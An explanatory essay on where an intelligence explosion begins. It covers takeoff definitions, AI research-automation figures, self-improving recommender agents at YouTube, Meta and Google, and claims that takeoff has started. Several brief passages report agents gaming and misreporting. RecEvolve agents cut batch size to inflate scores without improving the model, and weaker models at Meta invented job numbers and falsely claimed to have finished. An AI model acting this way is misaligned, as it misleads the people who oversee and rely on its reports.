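# Defining the starting point of an intelligence explosion

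## What an intelligence explosion is and why its starting point matters

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised period in which the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) grow very rapidly because AI systems are improving AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good proposed and named the idea in the 1960s. Researchers writing about it today mostly focus on AI research and development (R&D), the work of designing, training and testing new models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI, in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less.

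Putting a date on such a period is harder than defining it. A search engine that learns from its users' clicks already improves with use. Most people would say the explosion has not begun, but explaining why takes some work. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers and programs to write better programs. The explosion would have to start somewhere between these ordinary uses and a machine that designs its own successor without human help, but researchers have not agreed where. In an endnote, Chan and colleagues call it "tricky" to make the notion precise and leave that to future work.

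### Good's argument and the terms that grew out of it

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often dated 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at designing machines than its human designers, and could presumably design one better than itself. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

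An intelligence explosion requires repeated improvement, not just one better machine. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good tacitly assumes this repetition, in which one AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round.

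This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. A system improves itself or builds its successor, and the improvement also makes it better at improving. The last condition matters because a search engine that learns from clicks to rank results better does not obviously get better at learning from clicks. Ord uses the term much more broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly die out. Recursive self-improvement in his sense is already under way, but whether it will ever become explosive remains an open question.

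Whether it does depends partly on the strength of the loop, meaning how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces in the next round. If each unit produces 0.8 units, every machine designs a better one forever, as Good said, but the total gain from a first improvement of one unit never exceeds five units. If each unit produces 1.2 units, each round brings a larger gain than the last. Good's premises fit either number, so they do not establish an explosion by themselves. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identified the strength of the loop as the key issue in Good's thesis and called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the further thinking power gained by using thinking power to build better minds.

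The generation time, which is the time needed to go once round the loop, also matters. A developer can put a better AI model to work on research almost as soon as it exists, while a better chip has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. That is why Chan and colleagues concentrate on software. Even the software loop takes time, since training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord shows that if the generation time stays fixed, AI ability cannot approach infinity at a finite date, as it does in several economic models, however quickly the improvements grow, although it can still grow very fast.

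Good's argument puts the starting point at the first ultraintelligent machine, which he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). At most, his reasoning shows that a machine better than everyone at everything would be enough to set off an explosion. It gives no reason to think that a less capable machine wouldn't be enough. Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the process requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm. Even if the process requires more than that, a system could be bad at running a hospital and still be good enough at AI research to start the loop. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

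### Four choices behind any takeoff speed

Takeoff is AI's progress from a chosen starting level of ability to a chosen end level. Forecasters usually give takeoff speed as the time between the two. Anyone who quotes a takeoff speed has therefore chosen, often without writing it down, what to measure, where to start, where to stop, and whose progress to count.

Chan and colleagues suppose that AI systems have taken over all AI research, and calculate how long it would then take for the pace of progress to rise tenfold. They measure progress by the quality of AI software, and estimate its current pace from training efficiency, which is based on how much computing power is needed to train a model to a given ability. Recent estimates suggest that software improvements alone double this efficiency about every 4.5 months. Under the paper's central assumptions, each doubling takes about 76% as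 long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, by which time a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The data behind this are limited, and the calculation leaves out bottlenecks such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. Taken at face value, though, the curve shows that the length of a takeoff depends on the chosen starting point, even when AI progress is the same. The takeoff lasts 17 months when measured from full automation to a tenfold pace. Measured from when the pace has already doubled, it lasts between seven and eight months, by simple arithmetic on the paper's figures. Measured from today, it also includes the time until full automation, which nobody knows.

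The choice of measure can matter even more. Many recent models track how efficiently an AI system uses computing power, which avoids the hard problem of measuring intelligence. Ord objects that such models describe an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", in which the same computing power runs more and more artificial researchers who are no cleverer than before. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how a single measure should weigh doing old tasks more efficiently against doing new ones. Efficiency gains also vary with the level of ability being measured. They cite a finding that the price of running a language model at a given level has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, with cheaper hardware accounting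 for some of the fall.

The start and end points of takeoff can shift even within one publication. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models, by its own account, with people directing and checking. It twice describes a takeoff model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023. In one passage, takeoff is the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. In another, it is the time from AI that marginally speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers, which may be only a few years. Human-level AI marks the start of the first period and roughly the end of the second, so the "few years" estimate does not apply to the first.

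Authors most easily leave unstated whose progress they are counting. A single model that rewrites its own code has a feedback loop, as does a company whose models help build the next ones, and so does the world's AI industry as a whole. These loops need not take off at the same time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a group of laboratories becomes self-amplifying even though none of them would be on its own. An advance at one laboratory improves another's tools, which speeds up research elsewhere, and some of the benefit returns to the first laboratory. Examining only the loop inside each laboratory would therefore miss an explosion in the industry as a whole. The opposite mistake is also possible because companies use their newest systems internally first, so a takeoff inside one company could be well along before it shows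 in products that outsiders can measure.

### Why the start is hard to fix

Tyler describes machine design as a partnership in which machines gradually take over the human parts, with no sudden moment when people drop out. He expects human programmers to keep reviewing the machines' code, but less often as they come to trust it. Recent figures also show a gradual handover, though a quick one. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI company Anthropic reports that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly the half year to August 2026. In the summer of 2026, then, AI systems were doing most of the work at Anthropic by the first measure but not by the second. Neither series shows a natural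 point at which to say that machines took over from people.

AI systems also gain abilities unevenly. This already complicated the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. People disagree about whether AGI means matching people or exceeding them, and at which tasks. Toner observes that it once seemed possible that these differences would not matter in practice. If AI had advanced smoothly, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it would have met all the competing definitions at nearly the same time. But Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already produced better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem, while GPT-6, released by OpenAI in September 2026, fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can finish in hours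 or days. Tyler argued that this unevenness affects any starting point that refers to "roughly human-level" AI, because a machine that fits the description on average will probably be far above people in some fields and far below them in others. The date on which AI reaches human level then depends on which fields are tested.

AI progress was already speeding up before AI contributed much to it. For years, companies have been buying more computing power and hiring more researchers, which speeds up AI development without any feedback loop through AI. To detect an intelligence explosion, researchers therefore need a baseline rate of progress to compare with later progress, and they need to know what caused any difference. One measure of progress is the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. Chan and colleagues, citing the evaluation organisation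 METR, report that this length at first doubled roughly every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. These figures alone don't show how much of the speedup came from AI's help and how much from bigger budgets and better ideas.

Burtsev's model adds to the difficulty because it separates speed from self-amplification. More money or effort can produce rapid progress even while the effect of each improvement fades from one round to the next. A loop that has just become self-amplifying may also look like ordinary acceleration at first. If that is right, the slope of a graph could be misleading in either case, and someone who waits for a visible bend may notice the start only well after it has happened.

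### Who needs a starting point

Forecasters need to agree on when an intelligence explosion starts so they can tell real disagreements from differences in definition. Two people may expect the same events in the same years, yet one will call the takeoff slow because she counts from the first coding assistants, while the other will call it fast because he counts from human-level AI. Wording also has large effects on other AI forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers reported by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement among forecasters but not all of it, since people with similar training and the same data still reach very different views.

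AI companies need a definition of an intelligence explosion's starting point because some of their safety rules take effect only when a system reaches a threshold, and someone has to be able to tell when that happens.

A defined starting point matters to governments because it can give them warning. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an explosion would outrun normal policymaking, so officials would have to prepare their responses beforehand and put them into effect as evidence comes in. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report, among other things, what fraction of research contributions comes from AI systems and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Much of this information exists only inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more concrete trigger. They say planners should revisit any scenario that assumes a long wait for AGI once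 AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. The Anthropic figures show that such a trigger depends heavily on its wording. The company passed 50% some time ago when measured by the share of code, but in August 2026 it was only about halfway to that threshold when measured by the share of research done with only high-level supervision. A trigger set too late gives no warning, while officials learn to ignore one that goes off years before anything unusual happens.

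Writers have proposed four kinds of starting point. One view is that the explosion has already begun, because people and their machines have long formed a system that improves itself. Another is that it starts when AI reaches a certain level of ability, such as Good's ultraintelligence or the human-level AI that Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) expected to lead to an explosion. A more recent view is that it starts when the feedback loop can sustain itself, so that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. The fourth view is that it starts when AI measurably begins to advance much faster than its baseline rate.

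## How search and recommendation systems improve themselves

Search engines and recommender systems (the software that picks videos, posts or adverts for each user) are the most familiar machines that get better as people use them. A ranking model learns from what users click, watch or skip. Developers also run programs that try out different settings and designs for the model and keep the best. In 2026, engineers at Google and Meta described AI agents that think up changes to a live recommender, write the code and test it. These agents are language models that work through a task in many steps, running programs and reading the results. Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up the training of the language models it runs on. These processes differ in what they change, from the numbers inside one ranking model to the training of the next language model, and in how much of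 the work people do.

### Learning from clicks

A ranking model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, or weights. Say someone searches for how to fix a dripping tap. The model gives every candidate page a score, and the search engine lists ten pages in order of score. The user clicks the third, comes back after five seconds, clicks the fifth and does not return. The engine stores the query, the ten pages in their order, both clicks and the time between them. The quick return suggests that the third page did not help, and the fifth page seems to have helped because the user did not come back.

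One visit is weak evidence, since the user may have given up, so the engine pools many visits. It also has to allow for position, because people click whatever is near the top. Suppose the page in first place gets 300 clicks per 1,000 searches, when pages in that place usually get 280, and the page in fifth place gets 80, when the usual number is 50. The first page is doing about 7% better than is usual for its position and the fifth is doing 60% better, so the fifth probably belongs higher up, even though it gets fewer clicks.

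Retraining then adjusts the weights so that the fifth page would have scored higher for this query. The same weights also score pages for other queries, so clicks on tap repair results can change the rankings for queries about leaking radiators, including queries nobody has typed before. Once the developer deploys the new weights, users see results in a different order, and their clicks become the data for the next round of retraining.

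Recommenders work in much the same way but without a query, and they can draw on more than clicks. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube's engineers can choose among about a hundred signals and combinations of signals, such as watch time and survey answers, when they define what a model should learn to predict. Retraining on new data changes only the model's weights. Engineers still decide what the model learns to predict, how it is designed and what procedure adjusts the weights.

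### How much more data helps

If clicks improve rankings, a search engine with more users should learn faster, give better results and attract still more users. This argument featured in *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case in which the US Department of Justice alleged that Google's distribution contracts deprived competitors of the scale they needed to improve their search engines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. In August 2024 the court held that Google had unlawfully monopolised the market for general search services, and it later restricted the company's conduct instead of breaking it up. A finding of monopoly does not establish how much each extra click improves search results.

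The effect of past data on search quality is hard to measure. Common queries have the most past clicks and usually get good results, but they may also be easier to answer. Plotting quality against the number of past searches doesn't separate these two effects. A fair test would keep the same queries and vary how much past data the engine may use.

More data on any single query should bring diminishing returns, because making an estimated click rate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as much data. If 30% of users click a page, the standard error of the engine's estimate is about 4.6 percentage points after 100 showings, 0.46 points after 10,000, and 0.05 points after a million. If a rival page has a true click rate of 32%, 100 showings of each page are too few to determine reliably which is better. After 10,000 showings of each, the estimates will almost certainly put the two pages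 in the right order, and the next 990,000 will hardly ever change it.

More data should therefore help most with rare queries, where the engine has little data to learn from. It should also keep helping as people search for new things, because each new event or product starts with no clicks. The size of these effects in a real search engine has to be measured, and it depends on how well a model can apply what it learned from common queries to rare ones.

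*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) used search logs from Microsoft, which runs Bing, to estimate how additional data would affect the relevance of search results. Its findings suggest that sharing Google's click and query data with Microsoft may have only a limited effect on market shares. This is some evidence against a powerful loop in which more data attract users who then generate more data, at least for a search engine already as large as Bing. It is less direct evidence about whether more data improve search quality, because the extra data would change market shares only if they improved the results and users noticed and switched.

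The field experiment in the same research gives good reason to doubt that users would switch. In the revised paper, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) report that making people choose a search engine barely raised Bing's share. Google users who were paid to try Bing thought better of it afterward, and many wanted to keep using it. Many other users never switched back after the researchers changed their default to Bing, which is consistent with people paying little attention to their search engine. Using a model, the researchers estimate that Bing's share would double without such obstacles. In the 2025 version, they estimated that correcting users' beliefs and removing obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

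So Bing could have become noticeably better without gaining many users, and Google could probably have become somewhat worse without losing many. Data may improve quality more than the market shares suggest, or that effect may also be weak.

### How learning from use can make a recommender worse

A recommender's log contains reactions only to what the recommender chose to show. Suppose viewers would like two videos equally, and a simple system ranks videos by total clicks. On the first day, it happens to show the first video 70 times and the second 30 times. At a click rate of 10%, the first video gets seven clicks and the second gets three. The system therefore shows the first video more on the second day, which brings it still more clicks. After a few weeks, the log seems to show overwhelmingly that viewers prefer the first video, but almost all of the difference in clicks comes from the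 system's own earlier choices.

Dividing clicks by showings fixes this example, but not the whole problem. A video that the system has never shown has no click rate. Viewers may also come to like what they keep seeing, and the system would then look more accurate without making anyone happier. Engineers can reduce these problems by deliberately showing some items for which the model's predictions are uncertain, although this makes a few current recommendations worse.

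The loop can also optimize for the wrong goal. According to Wang and colleagues, YouTube wants long-term user satisfaction, but it can observe this only late and with a lot of noise. It therefore trains its ranking model on a substitute reward calculated from what users do during a session. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can get better at predicting a badly chosen reward "to the detriment of user satisfaction". For example, a headline that promises more than the video delivers will earn clicks, and a model that learns from clicks will get better at finding such headlines.

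Companies guard against this with A/B tests, in which they give a new model to a random group of users and compare them with users who still have the old one. A week or two of testing will catch a model that annoys people. These tests seem less suited to catching slow harm, since tastes may take longer than the test to change and both groups start with habits that earlier versions of the recommender helped form.

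### Automated searches for better designs

Retraining does not change a model's design, and for a long time people did the designing. In 2017 Google presented AutoML, a project that used one neural network to propose designs for others. Software trained each proposed network on a task, measured how well it did and used the score to improve its proposals. People supplied the task, the scoring method and the building blocks for the networks.

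Related tools search for good settings, such as the learning rate, which governs how far the weights move at each step of training. These tools save much tedious work, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten settings with five options each give nearly ten million combinations. Trying them all one after another, at three hours of training each, would take more than 3,300 years, so the software has to use earlier scores to guess which combinations are worth trying.

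However, Wang and colleagues describe the older methods as limited to choosing or recombining options from a fixed list. A search of this kind might find that a learning rate of 0.005 works better than 0.1, but it could not work out from the results that the model serves some group of users badly and then write new code to fix that. It also could not conclude that the model was learning to predict the wrong thing, because people had already decided what counts as a good score.

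### Agents that do the engineering

Wang and colleagues built a system at YouTube that is meant to remove those limits. Its two agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro language model and share an "experiment journal" that records every change they have tried and its result. One agent runs every five minutes to propose changes to the ranking model, start training runs and score the results on stored data. The other runs once a day. It picks the most promising candidates, tests them on a share of real users, collects the results and ends tests that show no sign of improvement.

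The proposing agent has three roles: it changes the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), rewrites parts of the network's design, and changes the reward. The model's prediction error on stored data can be used to judge the first two kinds of change, because what the model has to predict stays the same, but it can't be used to compare rewards. A model that has to predict only clicks will make smaller errors than one that has to predict both clicks and satisfaction, simply because its task is easier. For reward changes, the agent therefore queries user logs to find which signals correlate with good outcomes, writes a new reward, and checks whether a model trained on it ranks highly the videos that people watch for a long time.

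The live results give a good idea of how large the gains are. One of the two business metrics covers all of YouTube and the other covers the part of the site where the model ranks videos, but Wang and colleagues do not name either metric. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Change that the agents found | YouTube as a whole | Part of the site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New optimizer (RMSprop) | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
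| Training 4 times as fast | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Training a further 2 times as fast | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gated network design | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Refinement of that design | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward with an added signal | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
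| Four reward settings tuned | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Second part of the site: new optimizer (FTRL) | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Second part of the site: new network design | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

These numbers are small, as one would expect for a product that skilled teams have been tuning for years. Wang and colleagues compared them with the other launches on the same part of the site over the previous six months. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual ones on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the narrower one. The agents also took two weeks to find values for four reward settings that improved both metrics, a problem on which people had spent several months without success.

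The faster training may matter more than it appears to in the table, because it shortens the wait for every later experiment on that model. Together, the two speedups make training eight times as fast with no measurable harm to the business metrics. The agents have therefore cut part of the generation time of their own loop.

Engineers still give the proposing agent an initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. In between, the agents run about a hundred experiments a week, whereas people used to run between one and ten. Wang and colleagues put the engineering time per experiment at zero hours, which evidently excludes the time people spend on ideas and reviews. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

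Wang and colleagues also tested what makes the agent effective by having different versions of it try to improve the optimizer, each in six runs of 70 ideas. The agent did much worse without the journal of past results, and also when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues say that telling the agent it is an expert engineer is critical, but the margins of error for that comparison overlap too widely to show whether it helps after only six runs. The agent also tended to be cautious, for instance proposing a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. It became bolder after the engineers told it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation.

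#### A faster run with larger gains

Another Google team got larger gains in much less time. In *RecEvolve*, Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) set agents to work on a model that does the first, rough stage of recommending, narrowing a huge collection down to a list of candidates. One of the model's two networks turns the user into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each item, and the model retrieves the items whose numbers best match the user's. One agent proposed ideas, a second criticised them, a third wrote the code, and a fourth coordinated the work. If a change improved the results by enough, it became the starting point for the next change, and otherwise the agent system undid it.

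The agents finished 41 experiments in about two days, running five at a time. Ranking quality on stored data rose by about 20%, on a standard measure that gives more credit for putting relevant items near the top. More than half of that gain came from giving more weight in training to items that people had watched for longer. In a test on live traffic, user satisfaction rose by 3.77%, new items reached an audience faster, and people saw a greater variety of content. Pan and colleagues report the live figures without margins of error. They also note that teams rarely revisit such models after launch because they lack the time, so part of the gain may come from catching up on neglected work.

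In a separate session, the agents also found a way to raise the scores without improving the model. They cut the batch size, the number of examples the model handles at once, from about 8,000 to about 1,000. During training, the model has to pick out the item a user actually watched from among the other items in the batch. A smaller batch makes this much easier, so the scores go up even though the model has learned nothing more about users. People noticed the change and reversed it. If nobody had noticed, the system would have kept building on a false improvement, much like a recommender that relies on clicks on its own recommendations.

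The agents sometimes retested ideas that had already failed. After the 40th idea, the best of the run, they ran out of large changes and made only small adjustments, which the system kept undoing because they made the model worse. Pan and colleagues suggest that such agents explore a known range of possibilities well but may need people to point them towards a new one. Two days' work on one model is weak evidence for a general limit. Repeating the experiment with a stronger language model would help show whether it levels off at the same point.

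#### Meta's advertising models

Meta has published bolder claims with less supporting detail. *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)*, a company blog post from March 2026, describes an agent that improves the models that choose which adverts people see. The agent proposes ideas, starts training runs that may take days, shuts itself down while it waits and resumes when the results arrive. An engineer approves its plan and computing budget before it begins, and people make the final decisions about launches.

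Meta reports that three engineers using the agent produced launch proposals for eight models, whereas each model used to take two engineers. That is about a fivefold gain in proposals per engineer, though it doesn't measure how many proposals led to launches. Meta also says that the agent's work "doubled average model accuracy over baseline approaches" across six models, but does not define accuracy. A literal doubling would be very surprising for models that Meta calls mature, so the phrase may mean that the agent's improvements were twice as large as those from the usual approach.

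*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, September 2026) reports more modest results from a similar agent at Meta, and the blog post thanks many of the same engineers. On one small experimental model, the agent reduced prediction error by 0.44% when it pursued a single idea, and by 2.56% when it combined ideas about the model's design with ideas about efficient training. Both figures come from stored data, not live users. Gao and colleagues say the agent completed several times as many experiments per engineer as before, but give no exact figure.

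People supervise this agent more closely than YouTube's. An engineer can approve, change or stop the work at the end of each stage, from the first ideas to the final proposal. These checks are useful because the agent sometimes called functions that did not exist, treated a computer fault as a failed idea, or promoted a change after a single lucky run. It was best at identifying techniques that had worked on one of Meta's models and would probably suit another. Since Meta runs dozens of advertising models, and engineers have never had time for most of them, copying techniques this way may be very valuable even if the agent invents nothing.

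Gao and colleagues think the software around the language model matters more than how well the model reasons. With tools and knowledge specific to Meta's systems, the agent answered 68% of a set of practical questions correctly, against 16% for an agent with only general tools and 8% for a language model with no tools. This does not quite fit with the large difference YouTube's engineers found between two versions of Gemini. But Gao and colleagues also found that weaker language models could not run the loop at all, and that some of them made up job numbers and falsely reported that they had finished. Plausibly, an agent needs a good enough language model to run the loop, and beyond that point better tools and a better model both help. The models that could run the loop, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, were a year or more old when the paper came out, so the relative importance of the tools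 and the model may have changed since then.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

The agents at YouTube and Meta use a language model to improve a different kind of model, the recommender. A better recommender does not make Gemini better at proposing changes to recommenders. An agent can get closer to improving itself by working on the software and hardware that language models run on. Meta took a step in this direction in April 2026 with *KernelEvolve* (2026), an agent that writes kernels, the low-level code that carries out a model's basic calculations on a chip. Meta's advertising agent uses it, and it also works for other kinds of AI model.

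Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent in which two Gemini models write programs to solve a problem. Other software runs and scores each program. The system stores the programs in a database and shows promising ones to the Gemini models, which try to improve them. Because the scoring is automatic, the agent can test a very large number of programs without a person reviewing each one, but it works only on problems where a computer can check the answer.

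One of those problems was speeding up a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel multiplies large grids of numbers by splitting each multiplication into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split them, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This creates a loop, because Gemini models proposed the code that sped up Gemini's training, and newer Gemini models can then propose more code.

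A kernel that runs 23% faster does the same work in about 19% less time. If that cuts total training time by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than 5%. To keep making training faster, AlphaEvolve would have to find improvements in many different places. A 1% saving on a three-month training run is a little less than a day, and it leads to a better model only if the developer uses the freed computing power well.

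Google DeepMind reported other gains that contribute less directly to its AI work. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide, and by May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year. The agent also simplified a circuit in a coming generation of Google's AI chips and sped up a widely used piece of code for language models by as much as 32.5%. The time it saved people may matter more than any of these gains. Work on a kernel that used to take experts weeks now took days of automated experiments, which freed the researchers for other work.

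A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, the agent had found better rules for cache replacement, which decide what a computer keeps in its fast memory. This work had previously taken people months. Outside companies were also using AlphaEvolve on their own models. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its molecular models about four times as fast to train and use. In July 2026, Google opened AlphaEvolve to all customers of its cloud service (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

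These later results show that large speedups are possible on code that experts have not already spent years optimizing. They do not show how much faster AlphaEvolve has made the development of Gemini. The 2026 post gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% from May 2025 is still the best measurement of AlphaEvolve's effect on the development of its own models.

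## The view that it has already begun

When AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a machine helped build a better machine, as Good described, although nobody would call AlphaEvolve ultraintelligent. Tim Tyler thinks machines have been doing this sort of thing for a long time, and in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* he argues that the explosion started long ago.

### Tyler's argument

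Tyler accepts that no ultraintelligent machine exists, but he objects to Good including one in the definition. He thinks a system that can modify its own algorithm is enough, and that one already exists in what he calls the "man-machine symbiosis", meaning people and their machines working together.

Tyler's main example is the processor, the chip that runs a computer's programs. Engineers need computers to design a modern processor and sophisticated machinery to build one, so each generation of chips helps them make the next. Programming has changed in the same way. When Tyler started, he wrote machine code, the raw instructions that a processor carries out, for a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, and he spent much of his time saving memory. Later, software translated programs from languages that are easier to write, managed memory, rearranged untidy code and looked for errors. Tyler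 counts all of this as programming by machines, and by that standard machines were doing a large share of the world's programming decades before language models wrote any code.

Tyler argues that the designer of the machines is a network of people equipped with machines, and that both the network and the machines keep improving. For example, an engineer with good simulation software and expert colleagues on another continent can design a chip that the same engineer could never have designed alone. Tyler therefore calls it a fallacy to argue that the explosion cannot have begun while people still design the machines and are not getting any cleverer.

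If the designer is already part machine, the machine's share of the work can keep growing without any sudden change. Tyler therefore expects people's share to shrink gradually, until all they do is review code less and less often. He also doubts that progress will jump when the last people leave. By then, he says, machines will be writing most of the code, so progress will already be fast.

This last step is the weakest part of the argument, because the slowest part of a process can hold up all the rest. Suppose one round of improvement takes 100 hours of human work. If machines take over 90 of those hours and do the same work in one hour, a round takes 11 hours and is about nine times as fast. If machines then take over the other 10 hours at the same speed, a round takes little more than an hour. Handing over the last tenth of the work therefore brings an almost tenfold gain, at least as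 large as the gain from the first nine tenths. In practice, waiting for training runs would make the jump smaller. Tyler could also reply that reviews will shrink year by year, spreading the gain out. He may well be right that there will be no single day on which people leave, but there could still be a year or two in which progress becomes many times faster, and most people would want a name for when that began.

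### Back to the first brains

Once the self-improving system includes people and their tools, there is no obvious reason to begin its history with computers. Tyler traces it back to the first animal brains, which let animals simulate an action before risking it. In his account, the process sped up when animals began to use their intelligence in choosing mates. It sped up again when they found ways other than genes to pass things on to their young, and later with tools, networks and the internet. He places all of this within an older "technology explosion", which includes photosynthesis.

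His definitions allow for such a long history. In a video synopsis of *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, he defines an explosion as exponential growth caused by a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb, and intelligence as skill at turning sensory input into action that achieves goals with limited resources. As evidence of growth, he quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms 550 million years ago. That is about 37 doublings, or roughly a hundred-billion-fold increase.

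Brain size is a crude measure of intelligence, since elephants and whales have bigger brains than people. Growth also isn't enough for a chain reaction, because bigger brains would have to help produce still bigger ones. Tyler thinks they did this through mate choice, but Yudkowsky rejected the idea in an online exchange with him. An animal that prefers clever mates adds to the evolutionary pressure for cleverness, but it doesn't understand how brains work and can't plan a better one, and the mutations are still random. Brains may have had some influence on the design of later brains, but not in the way an engineer rewrites a program.

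An early start also makes the term much less useful. In the same passage, Moravec says that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two, around ten million times as fast as the growth he gives for nervous systems. Tyler's definition includes both rates, and would include any other exponential growth, even that of a savings account paying 2% interest. Someone told that the explosion is happening now therefore can't tell whether to expect the next doubling in a year or in 15 million years. Exponential growth at a steady rate also has no natural beginning, since it looks the same from every point on the curve.

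Part of Tyler's disagreement with other writers is about what "explosion" means. He uses the word for any exponential chain reaction, while most of them reserve it for growth far faster than before. But anyone who puts the start in the future still has to explain why a language model's help with AI research counts when a compiler's help did not.

One can accept most of Tyler's history and still divide it into periods. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about self-improving AI in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, starts from a picture much like Tyler's, in which people use some tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle. When the circles are short and each tool helps the next a great deal, the whole set can improve quickly in what he calls a "storm" of mutual improvement. Such storms usually die out soon,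 and Hanson counts no more than three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. On his account, we can still identify when growth changed pace, even though tools have always improved tools.

### Company leaders who say it has started

Some leaders of AI companies also say that it has begun, but they mean something much more recent. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He mentioned scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times as productive, and he called AI's contribution to AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

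Others had joined him by the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", which Axios describes as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Elon Musk had been saying the same since January, arguing that AI was already superhuman at many things. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of standing in the "foothills" of the singularity. Anthropic said that its model Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

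These statements rest on different kinds of evidence. Musk cites what AI can do, which is weak evidence that it is improving itself. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but cannot design a better calculator. OpenAI said its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which is impressive if true but is also evidence of ability rather than self-improvement. Anthropic's statement is more relevant because it concerns the feedback loop itself, and the company has published figures to support it.

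All of these people need investors, and saying that the most important technology in history has arrived helps attract them. Axios notes that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, writes that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in November 2026 and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. However, company leaders see models and internal results months before anyone else does, so their statements are some evidence, though weaker than the measurements behind them would be.

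Axios adds that the industry has not achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

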